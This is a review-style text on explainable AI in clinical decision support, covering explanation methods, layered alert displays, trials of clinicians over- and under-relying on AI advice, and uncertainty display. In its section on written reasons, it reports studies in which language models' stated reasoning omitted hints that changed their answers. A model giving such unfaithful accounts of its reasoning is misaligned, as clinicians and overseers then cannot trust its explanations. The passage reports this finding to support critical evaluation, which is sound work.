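The usual explanation for scans and X-rays is a heat map. The software estimates how strongly each part of the image affected the output, for instance by covering one patch at a time and running the model again, and colours the parts that mattered most. The map shows where the model found its evidence, but not what the evidence was. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam give the example of a chest X-ray with a bright patch over a suspected pneumonia (*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, 2021). The model may have responded to the cloudy lung, the outline of the heart, or a texture that comes from the X-ray machine. A radiologist who sees cloudy lung under the patch is likely to assume that the model responded to it too.

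Similar past cases show clinicians what happened to patients like the current one. The software turns each record into a list of numbers and retrieves the patients whose lists are closest. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, used this technique in an experimental tool for treating sepsis. The tool found the 100 closest matches in a database of intensive-care patients and reported, for example, how many had received each treatment.

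It is hard to decide which past patients count as "like this one". *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) cites an earlier study in which clinicians found examples less helpful, partly because patients who seem similar can have very different outcomes. Past outcomes are also a poor guide to treatment. If doctors gave a drug mainly to the sickest patients, those who received it may have died more often even though the drug helped them.

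A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to differ for the model to give another result. The software searches for a small change to the inputs that moves the score across the threshold. For the ward patient, the explanation might read "no alert if the breathing rate were 16". People explain things to each other in a similar way, so users can understand a counterfactual easily but can also easily read too much into it.

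Günther and colleagues give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to an applicant with $4,000 in her account and advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She will probably assume that $20,000 would also do, and that the advice will still hold in two years, when she is older. Neither is guaranteed if the model is complex. A doctor could make the same mistake by assuming that a breathing rate of 14 is at least as reassuring as 16, or that the counterfactual will still hold after the next blood test. Like a contribution, a counterfactual describes the model, so it is not a treatment target.

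### Summaries of the whole model

A whole-model summary describes how the system behaves across many patients. It might rank the measurements by their average contribution, or approximate the model with a few simple rules. The summary helps a purchasing committee notice that a model depends heavily on something odd, such as the time of day a doctor ordered a test. It can mislead when someone applies it to one patient, because a measurement that matters little on average may account for nearly all of that patient's score.

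Clinicians want some information about the system as a whole. In studies that Röber and colleagues review, pathologists wanted to know how cautious a system was and what data its developers had trained it on, and other practitioners asked how recent the model was. A ranking of measurements does not answer these questions about transparency. A short description of the system, available from every alert but not displayed on it, would probably serve better.

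### Written reasons with citations

The reasons a language model writes for a recommendation are also generated text, not a record of the calculation that produced the recommendation, so they may or may not match that calculation.

Researchers have planted an influence on a model's answer and checked whether its stated reasons mention it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran a related test on models that write out their working before answering. When a hint in the question changed the answer, the working usually did not mention the hint.

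Those models are now old and the questions were not clinical consultations, so the results do not give an error rate for current products. But they show that a detailed, sensible explanation can omit what changed the answer. A hospital can run a similar test by submitting the same case with and without a note that a senior colleague suspects pneumonia, then checking whether the diagnosis changes and whether the explanation mentions the note.

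Citations let a doctor check whether the cited paper exists, supports the claim and applies to the patient. If so, the advice has support, however the model arrived at it. The doctor should check the model's written reasons as they would a colleague's argument.

### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model produced its output, and plausible if it makes sense to the reader. Unlike MYCIN's rules, most modern explanations are only approximations, so someone has to measure how good they are.

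In *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support* (2023), Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues explain the predictions of a neural network that forecasts the diagnoses at a patient's next visit. Their software creates artificial patients who resemble the real one, runs the network on them, and fits a small decision tree to the results. The path through the tree becomes the explanation. The best version, which used a medical classification of diseases, scored 0.90 out of 1 for reproducing the network's predictions on artificial patients that were not used to fit the tree. A tree fitted only to real patients, without that classification, scored 0.73. Scores also fell when the software included less similar patients.

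Even a perfect score would show only that the tree and the network give the same answers, which they could do for different reasons. Making the result readable can also make it less faithful to the network. One explanation for a predicted heart attack listed a past procedure to open the coronary arteries, narrowed coronary arteries, and the absence of diabetic nerve damage at the last visit. A cardiologist would readily accept the first two reasons. But diabetes increases the risk of heart attacks, so the absence of one of its complications is a strange reason to predict a heart attack. If the network does use this reason, deleting it would make the explanation more plausible but hide a possible fault.

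*An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, 2026) describes how four intensive-care doctors in Germany assessed a mock-up of software that recommends ventilator settings. The mock-up included simplified if-then rules approximating how the system reached a recommendation. Three of the doctors found the rules easy to understand and well presented, and the fourth gave no answer. However, all four thought the rules unsuitable for clinical work. They feared that inexperienced colleagues would learn rules that nobody had validated, and one wrote "False security." The team would have kept the rules if it had asked only whether they were clear.

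### Whether to explain single predictions at all

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam go further and argue that clinicians should not rely on such methods to judge a prediction about one patient. A heat map or list of contributions does not show whether the model used good evidence. Günther and colleagues quote the remark in Ghassemi's paper that explanation "relies on humans to decide what a given explanation might mean". Readers tend to assume that the model used the evidence they would have used. The explanation also has errors of its own that the clinician can't see. It therefore cannot establish that a particular output is right, and testing the system thoroughly on many patients would give a hospital better assurance. Ghassemi and her co-authors still see a use for the methods when developers examine a model as a whole.

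Using a model that needs no separate explanation removes doubt about whether the explanation faithfully reflects how the model works. Röber and colleagues describe a model made of short, weighted rules that add up to the prediction, so a user can trace every result. However, a simple model may be less accurate for some tasks, and a clinician who can follow a rule still may not know whether it is medically correct.

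Günther and colleagues accept much of the criticism but think suppliers can address part of it. They propose an accompanying "explanation card" that lists which conclusions are safe to draw. For the heart-disease model, the software takes the 50 patients most similar to the current one, varies the age of each and records how much the predictions change. If the results differ widely, the card includes a warning not to read the plot as the effect of age. This makes the supplier, who has access to the model, responsible for the checking, but a doctor with two minutes will not study a chart of error limits. The check would be more useful if the software ran it in the background and withheld contributions that failed.

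Sivaraman and colleagues instead question the assumption that information from AI exists only to help a clinician accept or reject a recommendation. This information can also direct attention to something in the patient's record. A doctor who reads that a high score depends on a blood pressure of 60 may check and find that the cuff has slipped. The explanation is then useful even if its ranking of the other factors is unreliable.

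The objection holds when users look at the reasons and decide whether to believe the score, which is the use vendors most often suggest. It is much weaker when an explanation leads someone to check a fact. A display should therefore favour reasons that the user can verify at the bedside or in the record, shown with their values and times, over a precise ranking that nobody on the ward can check.

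### What changes a clinician's thinking

Sivaraman and colleagues provide the best evidence here on which details to show. They first observed six intensive-care teams on morning rounds. Then 25 doctors in specialist training thought aloud about four real sepsis cases, three with AI information and one without. The AI displays could include the patient's risk, what other doctors had done, and which of the patient's features were typical or unusual compared with similar cases.

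The unusual features influenced the doctors, but the researchers saw no influence from the typical ones. For one patient, the display flagged a history of heart-valve disease, although a recent heart scan had found none. Four of the five doctors who saw this looked for further signs and concluded that the patient could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI for that patient chose to give more than a litre. Typical features may accurately show that a patient resembles others with sepsis, but doctors already know what such patients look like.

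Merely mentioning a treatment also had an effect. For another patient, every display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid. Twelve of the 19 doctors who saw a display considered starting diuretics, compared with one of the six who saw no display, and nine of the twelve gave them. The groups were small, and the study could not show which decisions were better. But a designer should assume that naming a treatment on the first line will prompt some users to consider it, even if the text does not recommend it.

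Several doctors wanted the extra information only after they had formed their own impression. Others thought they would return to it if a patient did not improve or a new trend appeared. They saw little value in it for steps that guidelines already settle, such as starting antibiotics when they first suspected sepsis. These preferences suit a layered explanation, since doctors may not want a detail at first but may find it useful hours later.

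### Arranging the layers

The ventilator mock-up that Jung tested had two levels of explanation. The first appeared beside the recommendation and contained a warning about unusual input values and a traffic light with a percentage for the system's certainty. A button opened the second, which had tabs for the available inputs, the importance of each measurement and the simplified rules. Potential users had chosen these five items from 17 in an earlier questionnaire.

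Four doctors and four nurses discussed the design in separate groups, and both groups liked the first level. For the second level, the doctors chose the fullest version of the input list, which gave every value and when it was measured. The nurses chose the shortest, which showed only whether each value was available. "Not too much information! Keep it simple," one wrote. The nurses doubted they would use the second level at all. Both groups preferred a chart of the seven most important measurements to a longer one, but one doctor asked what consequences to draw from it.

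The nurses thought it important that the first-level warning give the exact value that triggered it, but the doctors did not need the value there. The nurses also wanted to correct wrong values and mark warnings as seen. When there was nothing to warn about, the doctors wanted a message saying so and the nurses wanted an empty space. Simply giving nurses brief displays and doctors long ones would miss some of these preferences.

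The doctors had all helped with earlier stages of the project and the nurses had not, so familiarity may explain part of the contrast. Nobody used the mock-up to treat a real or invented patient. Jung is still right that if nurses will probably not open the second level, nothing they need should appear only there.

Panigutti and colleagues chose a layered display after first trying to show everything at once. Their first screen showed each past diagnosis as a dot on a timeline, with numerical disease codes and a written explanation. In an online experiment, 41 health workers, mostly nurses and doctors, estimated a patient's chance of a heart attack before and after seeing the system's prediction. They typically moved their estimate a third of the way towards the prediction when it came with an explanation, and about an eighth of the way when it didn't. Many complained about the screen, though.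 One described "slight information overload", and others found the codes confusing or asked how often the system was right. All the predictions in the experiment were correct, so the larger shift doesn't show that the explanation helped people judge whether a prediction was right.

The redesigned version starts with a list of patients and their risks. One click opens basic details about a patient, and a second opens a sentence giving the relevant diagnoses and when they occurred. Further clicks show those diagnoses on a timeline and then the full history, where the codes appear only if the user points at a dot. Ten members of the project team judged it clearer than the original, but the researchers did not report a test with clinicians. This order suits a doctor reviewing a list of patients in the morning, but in an emergency, two clicks to reach the first sentence of explanation would be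 too many.

Some details should appear without a click, because clinicians who agree with the system may never look for them. The strongest case is a problem with the inputs, such as a missing, implausible or old value that affects the score, because the user has no other cue to check. Other good cases are a patient unlike those in the system's test data and a repeat alert whose main factor has changed since the last one. The software should show only the relevant line. If it opens the whole second layer each time, staff will learn to close it unread.

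### Three layers for the ward alert

For the invented patient with a risk of 21 per cent, the layers could look like this.

| Layer | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| On the alert | Breathing rate 26, up from 16 at 23:00. Repeat the measurements now and call the ward doctor if they are still abnormal. **Lactate result is 9 hours old.** |
| One click down | Estimated risk of deterioration 21 per cent; ward average 5 per cent. Raised the estimate: breathing rate 26 (03:00) and systolic blood pressure 98, down from 124 (03:00). Lowered it slightly: normal lactate (18:00). These factors changed the estimate and may not be causes of the illness. About 3 in 10 alerts are correct. |
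| Full record | Every input with its value, time and contribution in log-odds; missing inputs; the explanation method and how it fills gaps; whether contributions are stable in similar patients; the model's version, training data and test results, including the 10 in 50 deteriorating patients who trigger no alert. |

The line in bold is shown because it opened automatically. The old lactate result lowers the estimated risk, which would be 26 per cent without it. The alert includes the age of the result so the clinician can decide whether it is out of date, as the doctors in the ventilator study preferred. It doesn't name a treatment because the nurse can't prescribe one and naming one could influence the doctor before anyone has examined the patient.

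The nurse can act on the first layer without opening anything. The junior doctor, who has two minutes, needs the second, so the software could show it by default on the doctor's list. The intensive-care specialist may want the full record when comparing two patients for one bed. None of the layers can distinguish failing circulation from a painful rib, so the first instruction is for the nurse to go back to the patient.

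## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

The three layers of the ward alert are a reasoned guess about what staff need to see. Only an experiment can show whether staff make better decisions with them, and it has to measure those decisions separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. An explanation that only makes people agree with the AI more often will raise accuracy if the AI is usually right, so an average over all cases would make the explanation look helpful.

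Researchers also need to compare predictions with and without explanations, because the prediction alone often accounts for most of the gain. The experiments below used written cases (vignettes), simulated consultations or stored images. The participants were not treating the patients, so the results show how people judge a case on a screen.

### Right and wrong advice

The clearest figures come from 623 people without medical training. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked them to tell melanoma from harmless moles in photographs. Each person judged 12 images, and the AI was right about ten of them. Some people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images, or a short text by a language model. *Nature Medicine* published the study on August 4, 2026, according to HospiMedica's *New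 Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Change in accuracy when the AI was right (percentage points) | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but its confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

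Everything the researchers added to the bare answer increased both the benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice, and the written explanation had the largest effect on both. Over all 12 images, the written explanation still raised accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the bare answer.

That lead depended on how often the AI was right. People scored 4.8 points higher with the text than with the bare answer on images the AI got right, and 6.5 points lower on those it got wrong. With ten images right and two wrong, the net gain is 2.9 points. The gain and the loss would cancel out if the AI were right about 58 per cent of the time (4.8 × 0.58 ≈ 6.5 × 0.42). Below that, the text would have left these people worse off than the bare answer.

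Only about 30 per cent of alerts on the invented ward are correct. The 58 per cent figure comes from lay people judging moles, so it does not apply to nurses. But a hospital should not assume that an explanation that helped in a trial of an accurate system will also help with a tool whose alerts are mostly false.

Earlier experiments had already shown that explanations don't reliably protect clinicians from bad AI advice, even though clinicians have more knowledge to resist it with. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave hospital clinicians vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure. Advice from a deliberately biased model made the clinicians less accurate. Heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used did not significantly reduce the harm, even though some highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis.

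In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster and colleagues compared two styles of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays. Local explanations marked the area of the image behind the advice, while global ones compared the image with typical examples. When the advice was correct, physicians were more accurate with local explanations. They were also quicker to accept advice with local explanations, whether the advice was right or wrong.

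In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether the form of a language model's explanation matters. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 as a brief answer with little or no reasoning, a step-by-step argument, or a ranked list of five possibilities with a short justification for each. The table gives the share of cases in which radiologists chose the same diagnosis as the model, counting only the top item in the ranked list.

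| Form of the advice | Correct diagnosis with a correct explanation | Wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Step-by-step argument | 90.8% | 30.4% |
| Ranked list of five | 87.7% | 80.0% |

Radiologists with the step-by-step argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those with the brief answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps physicians catch the model's errors. Their figures support this only when the argument is compared with the ranked list, because radiologists accepted about 30 per cent of wrong diagnoses whether they saw the argument or the brief answer.

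Some of the advantage came from the model, which was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 per cent when it answered briefly. The advantage held after the researchers corrected for this difference statistically, but it was no longer significant when they kept only the cases that all three forms got right or all three got wrong. In those cases, accuracy was 94.0 per cent with the step-by-step reasoning and 89.6 per cent with the brief answer.

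Doctors did worst with the ranked list when the advice was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that listing five possibilities discourages a doctor from thinking of a sixth. The list's top answer was also wrong in seven of the 20 cases, compared with four for the argument, so its errors may have been harder to spot. Even so, a vendor who offers a list of alternatives as a safeguard against over-reliance should have to show that it works.

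### Physicians with a faulty chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

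Reviewers who did not know which advice each physician had received scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9 per cent with error-free advice and 73.3 per cent with advice that contained errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with advice that contained errors.

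These averages include the three vignettes for which both groups had correct advice, so they understate the gap between the groups on the three with planted errors. If the two groups did equally well when the advice was correct, the overall gap of 14.4 points in first-choice diagnoses came entirely from the vignettes with errors, and the gap on those alone would be about 29 points.

It is less clear how much of the gap is over-reliance, because the trial had no group without AI. Some physicians probably adopted a wrong diagnosis that they would otherwise have avoided. Others may have disbelieved the faulty advice but scored badly because they couldn't solve the case without the help that the comparison group received. Qazi and colleagues did show that 20 hours of training was not enough to make faulty advice harmless, but they did not vary the explanations, so the trial doesn't show whether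 a different presentation would have helped.

### What the explanation adds to the answer

In several experiments, users performed better when they saw the AI's prediction, but adding an explanation helped little or not at all. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time without AI, 87.7 per cent with its prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a heat map. The additional gain with the heat map was not statistically significant.

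In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. The model's predictions alone cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants received AI advice with feature contributions, similar examples, or figures on the system's performance. All three groups detected 60 to 62 per cent of infections, compared with 10 per cent when they used a conventional scoring rule, so feature contributions and examples were no better than performance figures.

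The 153 primary care physicians in Xu's study gained most from the prediction alone. They typed in possible diagnoses for photographs of many different skin conditions, a much harder task than telling moles from melanoma. The prediction alone raised the accuracy of their first choice by 25.8 percentage points, and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7. The difference was not significant, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), so the explanation may have done no harm, but it showed no added benefit.

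*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, by contrast, reports a benefit from explanations. Radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to scans with and without lesions, was 83.8 per cent with explained advice and 79.1 per cent with unexplained advice. The detection rate was 90.4 per cent in both groups, so the explanations seem to have reduced false alarms without helping radiologists find more disease.

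Marks on an image may be most useful here, because a radiologist who sees which shadow the software flagged as a lesion can recognise it as a rib or a blood vessel.

### Correct advice that clinicians reject

In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) report a trial with brain scans in which under-reliance on AI did more damage than over-reliance, the usual focus of debates about explanation. Fifty radiologists and 75 novices (physicians from other fields or medical trainees) looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 scans. They read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. The AI was correct on 80 per cent of the scans, according to *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), which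 describes the version of the study later published in *The Lancet Digital Health*.

Unsure readers often rejected correct advice, but they did so less when they saw annotations, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. Yesil reports that correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84, compared with no AI. For a reader who is right 80 per cent of the time alone (odds of 4 to 1), that would raise accuracy to about 88 per cent (odds of about 7.4 to 1). The annotations account for only part of this gain, because it includes the benefit of the prediction itself. The fall in rejected correct advice is ambiguous, because annotations that made all advice more convincing, including wrong advice, would produce it too.

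The balance between the two mistakes also depends on the proportion of predictions that are correct. With 40 correct and ten wrong predictions, readers have four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. If they rejected 10 per cent of the correct predictions and accepted 30 per cent of the wrong ones, they would make four errors of under-reliance and three of over-reliance. At the same rates, staff responding to the ward's 135 alerts would ignore four patients who needed help and make about 28 needless escalations. A missed deterioration is much worse than a needless escalation, so a hospital has to consider how serious the errors are as well as how many there are.

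Xu's primary care physicians also rejected much correct advice. The AI was right in about 79 per cent of their cases, but even with its help they put the correct diagnosis first in only about a third, though some listed it second or third. Their caution looks like sound judgement when the AI is wrong, but it reduces accuracy when the AI is right.

### Expertise

Experts are generally better at rejecting wrong advice, but it can still mislead them. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues showed chest X-rays to radiologists and to physicians from internal and emergency medicine, along with advice that was sometimes wrong. Wrong advice made both groups less accurate, whether it was labelled as coming from AI or from a human expert, even though radiologists rated the advice lower when they believed it came from AI.

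Dratsch and colleagues later measured the effect of experience more directly, in an experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the product, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3 and 45.5 per cent correctly, so even they were usually wrong after a wrong suggestion. The experiment did not include explanations, and its unusually persuasive start may have raised the error rate.

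When explanations are present, people with less experience of a task seem to gain more from correct advice. In a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues, annotations on chest X-rays significantly improved the performance of internal and emergency medicine physicians but made only a slight difference to radiologists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. The study gave only correct advice, so it can't show who would have noticed a mistake.

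Xu and colleagues did include wrong advice, and it appeared to have little effect on their physicians. It changed the accuracy of the physicians' first choice by no more than about two percentage points with any type of explanation, and none of the changes was significant. Press accounts emphasized the contrast with the lay participants. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, for example, says that incorrect assistance did not mislead clinicians.

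The physicians' accuracy, however, could not have fallen far. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, compared with 69.7 per cent for lay people on the much easier mole task. A physician who would have misdiagnosed the rash anyway does not become less accurate by accepting a different wrong diagnosis. The physicians may have resisted bad advice, but the result would look much the same if they had swapped one wrong diagnosis for another.

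A fairer comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. This supports the view that training helps, although the difference was modest.

One benefit of the written explanations was that physicians' confidence better matched whether they were right. The correlation between the two was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with the language model's text. A doctor who knows when a diagnosis is uncertain can order a test or ask a dermatologist, but accuracy scores don't measure this benefit.

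### Why reasons can persuade without informing

In Xu's experiment, the system showed similar images with the same label as its prediction. If it misclassified a mole as melanoma, the user saw a row of melanomas. The language model also generated text to support whatever the system had predicted. For one unusual but harmless mole, the explanation was "the shape of one half does not match the other half", a recognised warning sign of melanoma. The description was accurate enough to convince someone who didn't know that harmless moles can also be irregular.

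An explanation helps a user detect errors only if it looks different when the system is wrong. Of the ward's 135 alerts, 40 are correct and 95 are false. Suppose "breathing rate rising" appears as a convincing reason on 36 of the correct alerts and 76 of the false ones, since a painful rib also makes people breathe fast. Then 36 of the 112 alerts with that reason are correct, or 32 per cent. The nurse already knew that about 30 per cent of all alerts are correct, so she has learned almost nothing from the reason, though it may well have made her feel surer.

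Now suppose the clinician goes to the bedside because of the reason given, finds a harmless cause for 57 of the 95 false alerts, and mistakenly dismisses four of the correct ones. Of the 74 remaining alerts, 36 are correct, or 49 per cent, an improvement that comes from what she learns about the patients.

An explanation can help a user judge a prediction only if the reason it gives describes what the model really used. Otherwise, checking the reason will reveal nothing about the prediction. The user must also know enough to recognise a bad reason, which puts lay people and students at a disadvantage. Finally, checking must take little effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify independently.

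An explanation must also cover the part of the system that failed. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* describes radiologists working with software that determines how far a cancer has spread. One explanation let them verify individual lesions, so they could catch a lesion that the software had misread, but it didn't let them see whether the software had then combined the lesions into the right stage. Radiologists trusted a different explanation most, which followed their own reasoning more closely but took more mental effort to use.

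In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians trusted the AI slightly more when its reasons overlapped with their own. The correlation was only 0.09 and applied to cases where they already agreed with the diagnosis. Familiar reasoning is part of the difficulty, because an explanation that confirms a clinician's view is the least likely to make them re-examine it.

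Designers also can't find out whether an explanation works by asking users. The radiologists in Spitzer's experiment rated the three forms of advice about equally helpful, although they accepted far more wrong diagnoses with one of them. Nicolson and colleagues cite earlier work by Nagendran and colleagues in which how useful clinicians said explanations were did not match how much the explanations influenced their decisions.

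### Making users think first

If users agree with AI advice too readily, a designer can make them think before they see it or before they accept it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of doing this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some participants had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. The participants, who were not clinicians, replaced ingredients in meals to make them healthier. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with just showing the advice and an explanation. But participants liked the most effective designs least, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy thinking hard.

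Xu and colleagues tested the first of these ideas in diagnosis. Half of their participants answered before seeing the AI's advice and could then change their answers. The other half saw the advice from the start, then reconsidered their answers with it hidden. The order made no significant difference to final overall accuracy for either lay people or physicians.

The researchers nevertheless recommend that clinicians decide first, because seeing the AI's advice first made more participants "deferential", meaning that they got no case right when the AI was wrong. Among physicians who saw written explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. Among lay people, it was 8.4 points higher on average, a difference that was not significant after statistical controls.

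The measure is poor for these physicians, though. Someone who is right 11.5 per cent of the time without help has a 78 per cent chance (0.885 × 0.885) of getting two cases wrong. Most physicians would therefore count as deferential even if they never looked at the AI, provided the two cases were as hard as the rest. For a lay person who is right 69.7 per cent of the time, the chance is only 9 per cent. Xu and colleagues overstate their results when they call them "clear evidence" for deciding first, which is a sensible precaution with some support.

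There is also evidence against having doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic decision support in which suggestions improved accuracy significantly if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly at all if they saw them afterwards. This would make sense if people defend an answer once they have given it. Committing first protects doctors from wrong advice by making all advice less influential, so it makes most sense where the AI errs often or its errors are dangerous. With a very accurate system, it could increase under-reliance, which was the larger problem in the brain-scan trial.

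Advice on request had less encouraging results in Qazi's first trial, where physicians were free to ignore the chatbot. About 70 per cent consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, and the group whose chatbot advice contained planted errors still did markedly worse. People may even be more likely to accept advice they asked for, since they tend to ask when they are stuck.

All these designs take time, and explanations have not so far saved enough to make up for it. In the brain-scan trial, correct advice with annotations shortened reading by an average of 1.8 seconds per scan compared with no AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the ward, a junior doctor who spent 20 seconds recording a first impression would use a sixth of the two minutes available. Staff who resent the extra step can also get around it by typing anything that opens the next screen.

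Deciding before seeing the system's opinion also doesn't suit an alert, because the alert itself reveals that opinion to the nurse. The layered display at least directs her to the patient before showing the risk estimate. The intensive-care specialist, however, has ten minutes to choose between two candidates for one bed, and could reasonably write down a choice and the reason for it before opening the scores.

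A designer could also interrupt clinicians only when the advice is doubtful. Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained physicians six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

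Unlike a written reason, such a rating can turn red when the advice is wrong, because it doesn't come from the model that gave the advice. The physicians saw both cues together, so either could have produced the gain. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to notice than the mistakes language models make on their own, which different models tend to share. If all three raters make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the rating will be green even though the advice is wrong.

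## Showing how uncertain the system is

In Qazi's second trial, physicians saw a traffic light that could turn red when a recommendation was doubtful. Such a display depends on a good measure of doubt, and the right response depends on the reason for the doubt. A doctor who learns that a patient could improve or get worse should watch that patient closely. If nobody has tested the software on patients like this one, the doctor should probably ignore its estimate.

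### Where the uncertainty comes from

Two patients may have identical readings, yet one deteriorates and the other recovers. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Training the model on more past records won't remove it, although another test on the patient might. A probability describes it well, and if several diagnoses fit the same findings, a short list of them is more useful than a single answer.

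Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's training data, so more records could reduce it. If the developers had data on only a handful of pregnant patients, the estimate for the next one would depend heavily on who those few were. Developers can estimate this uncertainty by training ten versions of the model on different samples of the records. A spread of 18 to 22 per cent in the ten estimates for a patient matters little, but if they run from 5 to 45 per cent, the display should show that range, with a note that the data included few similar patients.

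Some patients, such as a child on an adult ward, are so unlike the training data that even a range is not credible. All ten versions may give the same wrong number because their training data has the same gap. The software therefore needs a separate check that compares the patient's inputs with the training records. If the patient fails the check, the software should withhold the estimate and show the reason, for example "No estimate: not tested in patients under 16".

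Clinicians seem to want different displays for different kinds of uncertainty. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 American prescribers about AI agents that could prescribe on their own. When the evidence did not clearly favour one treatment, 71.0 per cent wanted a list of options with confidence scores, and 15.3 per cent wanted the clinical data with no recommendation. When the system had seen too few similar cases, the share who wanted no recommendation rose to 46.9 per cent, and the share who wanted the list fell to 36.9 per cent.

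Most of these prescribers came from one university-associated hospital system, and they were stating preferences rather than treating patients. More than a third still wanted to see options with little basis. LaRocco and colleagues expect over-reliance to be most harmful when the options have little basis.

Uncertainty may also come from the medical evidence. İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics*, point out that databases can classify the same gene variant differently and that rare variants often lack laboratory confirmation. A better model can retrieve and summarise conflicting findings but can't resolve them, so the display should show that the sources disagree.

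### Checking calibration

A hospital can check whether a system's percentages are calibrated by running the system on the hospital's own past patients, grouping them by predicted probability, and counting how many in each group had the outcome. Suppose 200 patients were each given about a 20 per cent probability of deteriorating. If the system is calibrated, around 40 should have deteriorated, with the count usually falling between 29 and 51 because of chance. If 60 deteriorated, the estimates in this range are too low. A reliability diagram plots the observed rate against the predicted rate for each group, and the points for a calibrated system lie close to the diagonal.

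Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If the 200 patients were 100 surgical patients, of whom 10 deteriorated, and 100 medical patients, of whom 30 did, an estimate of 20 per cent would match the overall rate but be too high for the surgical patients and too low for the medical patients. The hospital should therefore repeat the check for each group it cares about. It should also check whether the system can distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. If 5 per cent of patients on a ward deteriorated, software that gave every patient a 5 per cent risk would be calibrated but would not help staff identify who was most at risk.

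Some confidence figures look like probabilities but are not. In a model made of many decision trees, for instance, a "confidence" of 80 per cent may mean that 80 per cent of the trees voted for the answer. A buyer should ask the vendor how the software calculates the figure and whether anyone has compared it with outcomes.

Checking the risk estimates against outcomes becomes harder once the tool is in use, because staff who treat patients after an alert will prevent some of the predicted deteriorations. Good care can therefore make accurate estimates look too high.

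### From one diagnosis to a set
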